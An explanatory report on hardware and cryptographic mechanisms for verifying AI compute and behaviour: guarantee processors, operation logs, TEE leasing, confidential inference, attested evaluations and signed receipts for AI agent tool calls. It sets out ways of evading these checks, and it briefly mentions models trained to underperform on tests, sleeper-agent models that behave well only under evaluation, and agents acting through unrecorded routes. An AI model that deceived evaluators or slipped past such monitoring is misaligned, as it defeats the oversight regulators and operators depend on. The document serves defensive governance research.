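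A retrofitted card could plug into a server and read the AI chip's memory directly, but the data would pass through several other components, where a skilled attacker might alter it. Nvidia's current confidential computing, which relies on a TEE, also blocks direct reads by other companies' devices, so Nvidia might have to change it.

Integration takes years longer than the other two routes because the chip designer has to build the guarantee processor into each new product.

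Software alone could produce some of the same records sooner. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are using TEEs to document how developers train their models. This method can support a developer's claims about training, but it cannot enforce rules because the developer could still run a different program that keeps no such records.

### Putting it in the data path

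A guarantee processor that monitors the AI chip from outside its data path can be fed false data. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer a design with an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the AI chip. The guarantee processor reads and controls this traffic, so it needs less information about the chip's inner workings.

The most promising place for a retrofit is the network interface controller, the card that connects a server's AI chips to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already uses custom versions of such cards as a security boundary between its customers. But in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 chips exchange data over separate high-speed links that bypass these cards, so an interlock on the card could not monitor that traffic. The designers would have to seal the whole rack as one unit, add guarantee processors to the switches inside it, or rely on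 direct reads of the chips' memory.

To see how data moves through a large cluster, the guarantee processors first set up encrypted channels:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips it will send to. It can use a local table, or ask an outside authority that may refuse or set limits.
3. It generates a random session key, encrypts it with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
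4. The recipients decrypt the session key, check that the sender is approved if the rules require it, and use the key to decrypt the data that follows.

Chips not on the declared list cannot read the data, so the guarantee processors can identify which chips are taking part. A regulator could use this to limit the number of chips in a training run.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. But an attacker who breaks into one device obtains the session keys of every device that sends data to it, and can read or forge their messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of their recent traffic with their private keys, which would expose forgeries.

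### Counting operations across many chips

A developer could evade a limit on the number of operations in a training run by lying about how it divides its computing. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a company that claims to use 80 per cent of a data centre to serve customers and 20 per cent for training, when it is using the whole site for one training run. A developer could also describe successive stages of a single run as unrelated projects.

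Their remedy is to attach a history to all data. Every interlock keeps a log of the operations that could have contributed to the data on its chip, with a separate entry for each chip involved:

1. The operator turns each chip off and on again to erase any stored data. The interlock gives its chip a new session number and sets the count to zero.
2. As the chip works, its own count rises.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its entire log.
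4. The receiving interlock adds any chips that are missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back to A.

| Event | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
| A computes | A: 2,000 | empty |
| B receives A's result and computes | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
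| A receives B's result | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

The total is 3,000, which is correct. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

A log entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 bytes for the count, so a cluster of a million chips would have a log of about 30 megabytes. Twelve bytes can hold numbers up to about 8 × 10^28, well above the limits in current proposals.

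Data can take time to send, and after the interlock has attached the log, the chip might do more work that influences the later part of the message. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for this work in advance and halts the transmission if the chip exceeds it.

#### Work done somewhere else

A developer could train a model partway on undeclared chips, then bring in the results disguised as ordinary training data. The log would start from zero and miss the earlier work. Petrie and Aarne propose two defences, both of which begin by recording a hash of any data that comes in from outside.

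The first is an audit, in which an inspector examines the data, perhaps by sampling it and tracing its sources, and confirms that people, not another AI model, produced it. The inspector then signs the data's hash, which must match the one in the log.

The second is a delay, which means the interlock admits outside data only if an auditor or a public blockchain recorded its hash long enough ago. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten runs in sequence. Petrie and Aarne put this at 30 months or more, but ten runs have only nine waits between them, which makes 27 months plus computing time. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop developers from secretly splitting a run between clusters that work at the same time, because those clusters have to exchange data constantly.

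Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation, but the log would record how much, so they could not add up to a large amount unnoticed. A model's weights would be hard to bring in this way because they take up so much space. The 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3 model take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

The method relies on an accurate count at each chip, which Petrie and Aarne assume rather than demonstrate. They suggest deriving the count from performance counters, the code sent to the chip or its power consumption. Users can reset today's performance counters, so the guarantee processor would have to block resets or compare the count with other evidence. The log also misses work whose results a chip never sends on, such as failed attempts at generating training examples.

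### From detailed receipts to a signed claim

The logs could reveal a lot about how a company trains its models. Petrie and colleagues would have the guarantee processors combine them into receipts that contain progressively less detail. With invented numbers, the process might go like this:

- Chips A, B and C contributed 3 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations to model K.
- The chips used a total of 9 × 10^25 operations to produce model K.
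- The chips used fewer than 10^26 operations to produce model K.

The company would hand over only the last of these, signed by the guarantee processor. A regulator could check that the model was under the limit without learning how many chips the company used or how it divided the work.

A claim about one model does not rule out a larger, secret one. To show that it had trained no model above the limit, the company would need receipts for everything its chips did, including signed records of idle time. The receipts would have to add up to the full capacity of its data centres. This would help with unrecorded computing, but only for chips the regulator knows about.

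A count is not enough to prove some claims, such as that a developer did not use a particular training method. For these, the guarantee processors need a record of which operations the chips performed on which data. Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer's software declare each operation as it happens, while the guarantee processor recalculates a random sample to catch false declarations. They estimate that this would generate 10 kilobytes of data a second for each chip. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, and a cluster of a million would produce data faster than a solid-state drive can store it. The guarantee processors would therefore have to divide the checking between them, which Petrie and Aarne think needs significant research.

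### Changing the rules

Any fixed set of rules would go out of date as AI methods changed, but a chip's owner must not be able to change them alone. The guarantee processor would therefore install new firmware only if a quorum of agreed parties had signed it. An update could also change who those parties are or how many signatures future updates need.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe how this could work between states. In their basic version, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules, so that none of them can impose rules on the others. Each version of the firmware expires after, say, three months, and a chip that has not received a new one locks down, so owners who dislike new rules cannot keep the old ones indefinitely.

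As with Petrie's licences, a refusal to sign could then shut down everyone's chips, so Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the life of the current version. The threshold for an extension is hard to choose. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public, then secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres. If the group has three members and an extension needs two signatures, any two members could refuse to sign and demand concessions from the third.

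Chips could report which version they are running, but a state might claim that some of its chips were lost in transit. Another option is to keep each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not approve two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

A chip could also fall back on a minimal set of rules when its firmware expires, instead of locking down. For example, it might still work in small clusters or run approved models. This would limit the power of whoever controls the updates, but owners could stay on the minimal rules indefinitely, and nobody could force them to install a fix if those rules had a flaw.

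### Why rival states might accept it

The 2024 memo argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they are confident that no serious effort to break them would succeed. Rival states have no third party they would all allow to inspect their most valuable AI projects. Under flexHEG, a device in each data centre would inspect the projects and release only the conclusion.

An open design is meant to make this acceptable, since each state could search the plans for backdoors and take apart samples. In a talk, *flexHEG* (2025), Dalrymple lists the absence of covert surveillance channels as a requirement. He argues that software can be free of exploitable bugs, citing a US military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017.

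If two blocs did not trust each other's engineers, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock down whenever the two processors disagreed. They could also put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie think the proposal could still be viable even if security then added 10 per cent to the cost of a chip instead of 5.

Dalrymple's original vision offered more privacy, because chips would enforce the rules entirely by themselves and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least for early versions. Many safety properties are too poorly defined for a chip to check. The enclosures would also need occasional inspections, and inspectors need a register of chips and their locations. The 2025 design therefore includes devices that sign claims but enforce no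 rules. Their owners can read each claim and refuse to send it.

### If one state secretly breaks the design

A shared design is a single point of failure. If one state secretly found a flaw that unlocked its own chips, it could do prohibited work while everyone else's chips still enforced the rules. It could also refuse to sign any update that would fix the flaw. Aarne and Petrie admit that even the possibility of such cheating could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states.

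They consider agreements that rely only on signed claims more stable, because a state that discovered cheating could respond immediately. Under enforced rules, it would first have to find a way to unlock its own chips. In their simple model of two rival blocs, an agreement could hold if the first to defect has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the AI race, values victory about 1.5 times as highly as the existing balance of power, and sees at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in a race. These figures are close to break-even. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for staying in. A secret flaw that left the other bloc's chips locked could easily raise the defector's chance of winning above 75 per cent.

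The devices could be flawed from the start, because the states under scrutiny may help design or make them. The National Security Agency is suspected of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie think such weaknesses would be even harder to spot in a physical enclosure, because the science of securing enclosures is less developed than cryptography. They also think governments can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, though the cost per chip is hard to estimate.

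### The cost of handling all the traffic

Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to add no more than about 1 or 2 per cent to costs in ordinary use, or 5 per cent where regulations require it. Whether an interlock can meet this target depends largely on how much traffic it has to encrypt. They estimate about 75 operations for each byte and compare the total with the H100's capacity of 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second:

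share of capacity = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic to encrypt | Gigabytes per second | Share of an H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the wider network | 128 | 0.5% |
| Fast links between nearby chips | 900 | 3% |
| Chip to its own memory | 3,000 | 11% |

(The printed formula for the wider network repeats the memory figure of 3,000, but its result of 0.5 per cent is right for 128.)

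These are rough calculations, not measurements of a working interlock. Specialised circuits could encrypt data more efficiently than the AI chip. But the figures leave out delays, which matter because chips in a training run often wait for each other's results. Petrie and Aarne note that the H100's existing encryption already slows its connection to the host computer.

The operation logs also add traffic. Petrie and Aarne call 30 megabytes insignificant beside the gigabytes that chips usually exchange, and a card that handles 100 gigabytes a second could send that much in 0.3 milliseconds. But the interlock attaches the log to everything it sends, so the burden would be much heavier for a program that sends many small messages. Some devices could reduce this burden by summarising the counts for a whole group of chips.

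If encrypting all the traffic required too many resources, the devices could instead authenticate a secret, random selection of it. This would require far fewer, but the data would no longer be confidential, and an attacker who altered only a few messages might escape notice.

An early prototype measures a chip's power consumption from outside and does not handle the chip's traffic, so it does not settle the cost. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues also described work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements.

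The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) opened a funding round for research on whether the design is feasible. Another announcement, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, cites simpler precedents in consumer products, such as Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining with some of its graphics chips. Petrie and Aarne think a full development project would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four parts total about 40 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts into a working system.

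### A rule about computing is not a rule about behaviour

A guarantee processor can enforce only rules that it can check from the computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches a program for security flaws. The operations are the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so the device cannot distinguish the two uses.

Limits on training also control what a model can do only indirectly. A developer could train many small networks, each under the limit, and combine them into a larger system outside the sealed devices. The guarantee processors would treat each network as a complete model. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model and suggest setting the limits lower to allow for it. A developer could also take the weights of a compliant model and continue training it on ordinary chips. To prevent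 this, the devices could encrypt the weights so that only other flexHEG devices could run the model.

A rule could address behaviour more directly by requiring tests. The guarantee processors would run an agreed set of tests at intervals during training, and block further training if the model showed a dangerous ability. They could prove that they tested the right model and that nobody altered the scores. But a developer might train the model to do badly on the tests, which Petrie and colleagues regard as a very difficult open problem. The guarantee processors might be able to verify that the developer had not done this, but it would be hard to do so without revealing the developer's training methods.

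## Models leased and tested inside isolated hardware

The guarantee processor is still a prototype, but cloud companies already rent out machines with trusted execution environments (TEEs), which they often call enclaves. Developers have used TEEs to lend out a model without giving away its weights and to sign the results of safety tests. These TEEs have no special casing and enforce no international rules, but they show how much an outsider can learn from hardware already on sale.

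### A lease with an off-switch

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, built a prototype called AIGovTool with the start-up Mithril Security. Their *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (30 November 2023) describes a scenario in which the owner of a valuable model leases it to a borrower, who runs it on the borrower's own premises. Normally the borrower could copy the weights, but AIGovTool keeps them inside a TEE. It also reports usage to the owner and lets the owner switch the model off.

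Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* sets out the sequence:

1. The owner ships the borrower a server with an Intel processor. Its TEE will run the leasing software, but the model isn't on it yet.
2. The owner starts a server of its own and sets the number of queries the borrower may make.
3. The TEE contacts the owner's server and sends a signed report. From this the owner can check that the TEE isolates its memory properly and has loaded the right software. The two machines also agree on an encryption key that nobody else has.
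4. The owner sends the encrypted weights.
5. Before answering each query, the leasing software checks with the owner's server that the borrower has some of the budget left.
6. When the budget runs out, the software requests more, and the owner approves or refuses.

Attestation goes only from the borrower's machine to the owner. The borrower can read the open-source leasing software but gets no signed evidence about the model.

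To withdraw permission, the owner shuts down its server. Every later query fails because the leasing software can't get approval. This is much faster than refusing one of Petrie's licences, since the borrower has no stored allowance to use up. But the borrower needs a working connection to the owner for every query, so a crash at the owner's end has the same effect as a refusal.

The switch also stops much less than a lock in the chip would. It disables one copy of one model, and the borrower can still use the processor for anything else. The usage reports count queries but don't show what they were for. A regulator would gain no power from the arrangement unless the owner shared control of the server.

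The demonstration used COVIDNet, a small model that detects signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In it, the software blocked queries after the user had used up the budget and after the owner had shut down the server. The Future of Life Institute said that the prototype was not necessarily ready to deploy, because ordinary processors run AI models slowly and some attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures. It suggested that a country like the United States could one day lease advanced models to its allies this way.

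Mithril Security no longer maintains BlindAI, the software it used to build the prototype, and has moved to a successor that runs on AI chips. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presented the partners' next joint project, AICert, which uses a Trusted Platform Module to tie a model's weights to the code and data that produced them. AICert worked only for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and only with publicly available data on Microsoft's Azure cloud. No third party had audited it.

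### Confidential inference

Running a trained model is called inference. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, explains how to do it so that the people who operate the machines can't read the users' data or the model's weights. The design assumes that the user, the model's owner, and the service provider that runs the machines don't trust one another.

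To protect users' data, the user's software first checks an attestation from the TEE, then encrypts the prompt so that only that TEE can decrypt it. The reply is encrypted for the user in the same way. Some services instead decrypt the prompt at the provider's end before forwarding it to the TEE. This can still protect the weights, but it lets the provider read everything the user writes. Customers of a service that advertises "confidential computing" should therefore ask whether it protects their data or only the model's weights.

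The weights stay encrypted in storage, and a separate key management system holds the decryption key. The trusted execution environment (TEE) generates a temporary key pair and sends the public key in a signed attestation. The key management system checks the attestation, encrypts the decryption key with that public key, and sends the result to the TEE. Only the TEE can recover the decryption key from this message, and it then uses the key to unlock the weights.

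This makes the rule for releasing the key as important as the chip. If the model's owner uses the cloud company's own key management system, an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account could edit the rule and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. Running the key management system inside the TEE avoids this but is harder to build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report on model theft that requires this arrangement for the most dangerous models.

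The parties also have to know what the software in the TEE does. An attestation contains a hash of that software, which is useful only if someone can connect it to readable code. The parties therefore need to be able to inspect the source code, and ideally each of them should be able to compile it and get an identical program. Otherwise, a model's owner who compiled it alone could add a function that copies out the prompts. When someone finds a flaw in an approved version, the key management system has to stop accepting that version. Otherwise, an attacker could run it, still get a valid attestation, and exploit the flaw to steal the weights.

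The paper does not cover training, fine-tuning or the security of the links between AI chips, and it is not a complete security review. Its design protects the weights only while the model is running, so an insecure backup elsewhere could defeat the whole system.

The paper covers secrecy but not whether the model behaves well. Strong secrecy for users could even make supervision harder. If only the user can read the prompts, the model's owner can't search them for signs of misuse unless the search software also runs inside the TEE.

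### What AI chips on sale can attest

Large models run on several chips at once, which early confidential computing on AI chips did not support. As recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* called this lack of multi-chip support the central limitation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, have since run models on eight Nvidia B200 chips in one machine, with the links between them encrypted.

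Such a machine needs two attestations. The main processor signs a measurement of the software, and the AI chip signs a report on its own state. The AI chip releases the keys for the encrypted session only after both have passed. Commercial tools exist for these checks. For example, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) used Intel's attestation software for the processor and Nvidia's attestation service for an H100. An outsider who relies on Nvidia's service trusts Nvidia both to make the chip and to check it.

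The protection now causes fairly little slowdown if the software is set up well. In tests by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, running a large model confidentially reduced its speed by about 1.5 per cent on four chips and 3 per cent on eight. Unsuitable settings increased the slowdown to 30 to 40 per cent. Training on eight chips was 10 to 13 per cent slower, because the chips had to encrypt the results they constantly exchanged.

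These tests measured only the TEE's performance overhead, on the assumption that it was secure. They also did not measure traffic between machines, which matters a great deal for training runs that use thousands of chips. Another finding was that confidential mode disables the usual tools for profiling the chip's work, because they might leak secrets. This complicates proposals to meter computing, since a meter that relied on those tools would have to run inside the protected area or do without them.

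Customers of the biggest AI services cannot yet get this kind of evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered Nvidia's confidential computing through the interfaces customers use to reach their models. Google rents out confidential machines but does not run Gemini on them for ordinary customers, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a confidential service.

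Even customers who rent a confidential machine directly may still have to trust the cloud company. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), Stanford's Hazy Research group demonstrated private conversations with a model on an H100 in Azure. The group acknowledged that its users still had to trust Azure because some of the code that ran the virtual machine was closed-source.

### Tests that the hardware signs

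A safety test usually involves two secrets. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the tester doesn't want to hand over the questions, since the developer could train the next model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, put both inside a TEE:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the program that marks the answers.
2. The TEE starts up and produces an attestation, which the auditor and the developer each check.
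3. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test.
4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the model and the test program from interfering with the rest of the software. It releases a single overall score.
5. The hardware signs the score together with the hashes of the model and the test, and the TEE sends the result to a public log.

They tried this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta. Nitro Enclaves run on ordinary processors with limited memory, so they had to compress the weights to four bits each. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summarization), and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the compressed model on the same number of processor cores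 without a TEE, and an uncompressed version on an Nvidia L40S chip.

| | In the TEE | Same cores, no TEE | Nvidia L40S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU answers correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, generating 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the TEE and 8 minutes on the L40S. With the TEE, the prototype costs about 48 times as much as the AI chip ($5.80 ÷ $0.12). Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that figure is for the ordinary processor without a TEE ($2.61 ÷ $0.12).

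Most of that cost comes from using ordinary processors, and the TEE itself only roughly doubles the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on suitable AI chips to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected inference. The later measurements on B200 chips suggest the extra cost of running the model could be far lower.

Outsiders who don't trust Amazon, the hardware's maker, need another signature, so the developer could repeat the test on TEEs from several makers. But this would increase the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one of the TEEs could expose the weights and the questions.

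#### Testing a commercial model

Llama's weights are public, so the prototype had no secret model to protect. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first test of one organisation's secret model on another's secret questions. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, inside a TEE on an H100. They also tested it with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, using private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset.

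Keeping test questions secret helps prevent models from being trained on them. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark data. A tester who sends questions through a company's ordinary interface reveals them to the company, and can then rely only on a contract to stop the company from reusing them.

Commercial testing also involves secret code. Google may not want to reveal exactly how its model runs, but the tester needs to know that Google's code won't leak the questions. Under the proposal, each party can black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the TEE. Both parties must approve the code before it runs.

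Trask and colleagues say that the secrecy holds unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude. In their pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the testers relied on a TEE in a building controlled by the company they were hiding the questions from. A cloud provider with no stake in the result would give stronger assurance.

### Certificates for training runs and outputs

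Hardware could also sign records of work other than tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes workload certificates for the jobs that a cluster of AI chips runs. One certificate might confirm that particular code and data produced a model, which AICert already does for fine-tuning. Another might confirm that a particular model produced a piece of text from a particular input.

Before each job, the operator would declare whether it was training or inference and where in memory the weights and data would be. System software on the chips would check the declaration and sign the certificate. The check is necessary because an operator could disguise a prohibited model as harmless data, but detecting such disguises reliably is still an open problem. The chips would also need a secure boot process that lets them start only with approved system software and that the operator could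 not turn off unnoticed.

Operators could withhold certificates, so the proposal has several ways to reveal missing ones:

- Each chip could keep a count of its certificates that can only go up. If the chip signs a statement that it has issued 412 and the operator hands over 411, the inspector knows that one is missing.
- As with flexHEG's receipts, the computing recorded in the certificates should add up to the full capacity of the operator's chips.
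- Offline licensing could slow or stop the chips until the inspector confirmed that the certificates had arrived.

An operator might also connect ordinary chips to the cluster and use them for the unrecorded work. To prevent this, each chip would require proof that the others were running the same approved software.

### What a certified score proves

Suppose a developer publishes a certificate that model M scored S on test T. The numbers here come from the MMLU run by Schnabl and colleagues, in which the compressed Llama model answered 257 of 500 questions correctly, or 51.4 per cent. Leaving out some details, the certificate is:

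certificate = Sign( software measurements, H(M), H(T), S )

H is the hash function, and T includes both the questions and the marking program. If nobody has broken into the TEE or stolen its signing key, the certificate proves that a TEE with known software ran T on M and that the result was S. The developer could not have changed the score, dropped the hardest questions or secretly substituted a better model.

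The score has a margin of error, which the signature does nothing to reduce. If the 500 questions are a random sample of a larger set, the standard error is:

√(0.514 × 0.486 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.022

The model's true rate on the larger set is probably between about 47 and 56 per cent. If a regulation required 50 per cent, the tester would need to ask more questions to determine whether this model had passed.

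#### Whether T is a good test

A hash of the marking program and a hardware signature on its results don't show that the test is good, because a program that gave every model full marks could have both. Someone the public trusts has to read the test and judge whether it measures anything relevant to safety. This is harder when the questions are secret, because outsiders see only the hash and have to rely on the auditor and the regulator.

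The developer can also choose which results to publish. Trask and colleagues mention an AI company that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best score. If each test had been signed, all 27 certificates would be genuine, but an outsider would still need to know about the other 26 attempts to interpret the published score.

#### Whether M behaves the same outside the test

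The MMLU prompts required a single-letter answer from A to D. A deployed model may hold long conversations, follow a company's instructions or use other software, and a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of how it will handle any of these.

The developer may also have trained the model to pass the tests, which is a problem for flexHEG's tests too. Aguirre and Millet cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained "sleeper agent" models that behaved well during evaluation and badly later. A certificate of the training data would help inspectors look for such tricks, but they would still have to recognise them.

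#### Whether M is the model in service

After a successful test, the developer could put a different model into service. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by attesting the deployment too. The TEE that serves users downloads the test certificate from the public log, computes the hash of the weights it received, and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the certificate. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the test score. A user who gets a dangerous answer can show the statement to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

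Large models may not fit in the TEE used for testing, so the protocol allows a developer to test a compressed copy and serve the original. A signed record proves that the copy came from the original, but the two can perform differently. In the prototype, the uncompressed Llama scored 58.9 per cent on MMLU and the compressed one scored 51.4 per cent, although a difference in how much text each could take in contributed to the gap. Testing the compressed copy could also miss a dangerous ability that the original has.

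Attested deployment also protects only the users whose software checks the attestation. A company could serve M to customers who ask for evidence and another model to everyone else, and each signed reply would still be genuine. To rule this out, a regulator would need a complete set of workload certificates from all of the company's chips.

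## Signed receipts for the actions of AI agents

An AI agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that send emails, move money or change files. A certificate that links a reply to a tested model doesn't record what the agent did with those tools. Several recent proposals would therefore produce a signed receipt for each tool call, so that the agent's owner or an investigator can later reconstruct what happened.

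Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer service and lets it refund up to $500 without asking anyone. A customer complains about an order, and the agent looks up the order, refunds $400 and emails the customer. The receipt for the refund might contain these fields:

| Field | Content in this case |
|---|---|
| Action | The refund function of the payment tool |
| Arguments | A hash of the order number and the amount |
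| Time | When the agent made the call |
| Identity | The agent, the account it used and the person or department it acted for |
| Policy decision | Allowed under version 3 of the refund policy |
| Outcome | Success, with a hash of the payment company's reply |
| Previous receipt | The hash of the receipt before this one |
| Signature | Covers all the other fields |

Receipt formats differ in their requirements. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for controlling what agents do, also requires the context at the time of the decision and the name of anyone who approved the action. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) prescribes one exact way of writing out the fields, because the same facts in a different order would produce different bytes and the signature would not match.

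Hashing the arguments keeps receipts small and customers' details out of the log, but an investigator then has to get the original arguments from somewhere else to learn what the agent did. A plain hash may also hide very little, because anyone could hash all 50,000 amounts from one cent to $500 and look for a match. To prevent this, the shop should add a long random number to the data before hashing it.

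### A chain of three receipts

Each receipt includes the hash of the one before. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against signed mandates, uses this rule:

h(i) = H( h(i−1) ‖ r(i) )

Here r(i) is the content of receipt i and h(i) is its hash. A TPM's registers work the same way. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the shop's chain might look like this:

| Receipt | Action | Previous hash | Own hash |
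|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | 0000 | 7c1a |
| 2 | Refund $400 | 7c1a | e04b |
| 3 | Email the customer | e04b | 93f2 |

If someone changes $400 to $40 in receipt 2, its content no longer hashes to e04b. The forger could replace e04b with the altered receipt's hash, say 5d88, but receipt 3 would still contain e04b, so the chain would break there. Deleting receipt 2 also breaks the chain, because receipt 3 contains e04b and the only receipt left before it has the hash 7c1a.

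*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain of this kind on logs of ten entries, protected by codes that only the holder of a secret key could compute. In 500 trials, the checking program detected every altered field, deleted middle entry, swapped pair of entries and forged code. The attacker never had the key, and no trial removed the last entry.

An operator who has the signing key can change receipt 2, recalculate the later hashes and sign everything again. An operator without the key can still delete receipt 3, since receipts 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves. The shop could expose both kinds of tampering by regularly giving the latest hash, here 93f2, to someone outside. *Mandato* has an outside service timestamp a checkpoint for each batch of records, and *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, also supports storing the latest hash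 elsewhere. Receipts issued since the last checkpoint remain unprotected, so with hourly checkpoints the operator could drop up to an hour of them.

An outside copy of the last hash doesn't help detect an action that never produced a receipt. If the agent issues another $400 refund over a connection that produces no receipts, the chain is still valid and its last hash still matches the outside copy. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator, but its checkpoints can show only that no recorded decision has disappeared.

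### Finding actions that nobody recorded

The shop could discover the extra refund by comparing its receipts with the payment company's statement. More generally, Zhao (2026) states in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that anyone who claims an agent's log is complete needs another record, which the agent doesn't write and which must include every relevant action.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. Under the firm's policy for March, every external email with an attachment needed a permission that named the recipient and the file and that a person had approved in advance. An auditor can compare the agent's own log, the log of the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

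- One email appears in all three. A person approved the permission at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the right file to the right recipient four seconds later.
- Another email went to a press address after a user confirmed it in the agent's chat window. The server had issued no permission for it, so the firm broke its policy.
- For a third email, the agent's log names no permission, and the firm had lost the server's records for that hour while moving its storage. The auditor cannot decide whether it complied.

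The press email alone disproves a claim that every email complied. To support such a claim, the auditor would have to match every email the agent sent with a permission. The auditor would also need each action's arguments, such as an email's recipient. Zhao notes that the minimum audit fields in AIMS, a draft on agent authorisation, include the requested action but not such details. An auditor with only those fields could not tell an email to the firm's lawyer from one to the press.

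*Hearsay* (2026) gets its independent record from the connection between the agent and its model. The harness, the software that runs the agent, can omit events from its own log or invent them, but it has to call the model to get anything done. A process outside the harness's control records each request and reply in a chained ledger. One automatic check looks for events in the ledger that are missing from the harness's log, and another looks for the reverse. Automation is important because giving examiners the ledger as well as the log did not improve their answers. Most of what they cited from the ledger was the agent's own words, and the ledger proves only that the agent produced them.

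### A signing layer beside the agent

Receipts are easiest to produce next to the agent, where one program can see all the tool calls that pass through it. Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, puts a layer between the agent and its tools. The layer hashes the arguments, forwards the call, hashes the result and sends the record to a local service for signing. Small "audit agents" compare the receipts with a written list of what the agent may do. If something looks wrong, they can require the agent to give a signed explanation, and a controller can pause it or block its tools.

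Gupta tested the system in 150 episodes, with agents built on fairly small models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. It detected misbehaviour in an average of 11.9 seconds, compared with 21.8 seconds for ordinary log monitoring and 35.4 seconds with no verifier. The system slowed the agents by less than 6.5 per cent. Removing the signing layer increased the detection time by 13.4 seconds, more than removing the audit agents did.

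These results warrant caution because the figures in the paper's text don't match those in its table. The improvement over log monitoring is 12.4 per cent in the text, but the detection times in the table imply 45 per cent. Stopping misbehaviour after detection takes about six seconds according to the text and 9.2 seconds according to the table. The false-alarm rate is below 7 per cent in the text and 9 per cent in the table.

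Gupta also says that the agent cannot act undetected, because every valid tool call must pass through the layer. This is true only if the agent has no other route to the outside world. Since the signing service runs on the operator's machine, the receipts offer little protection against a dishonest operator.

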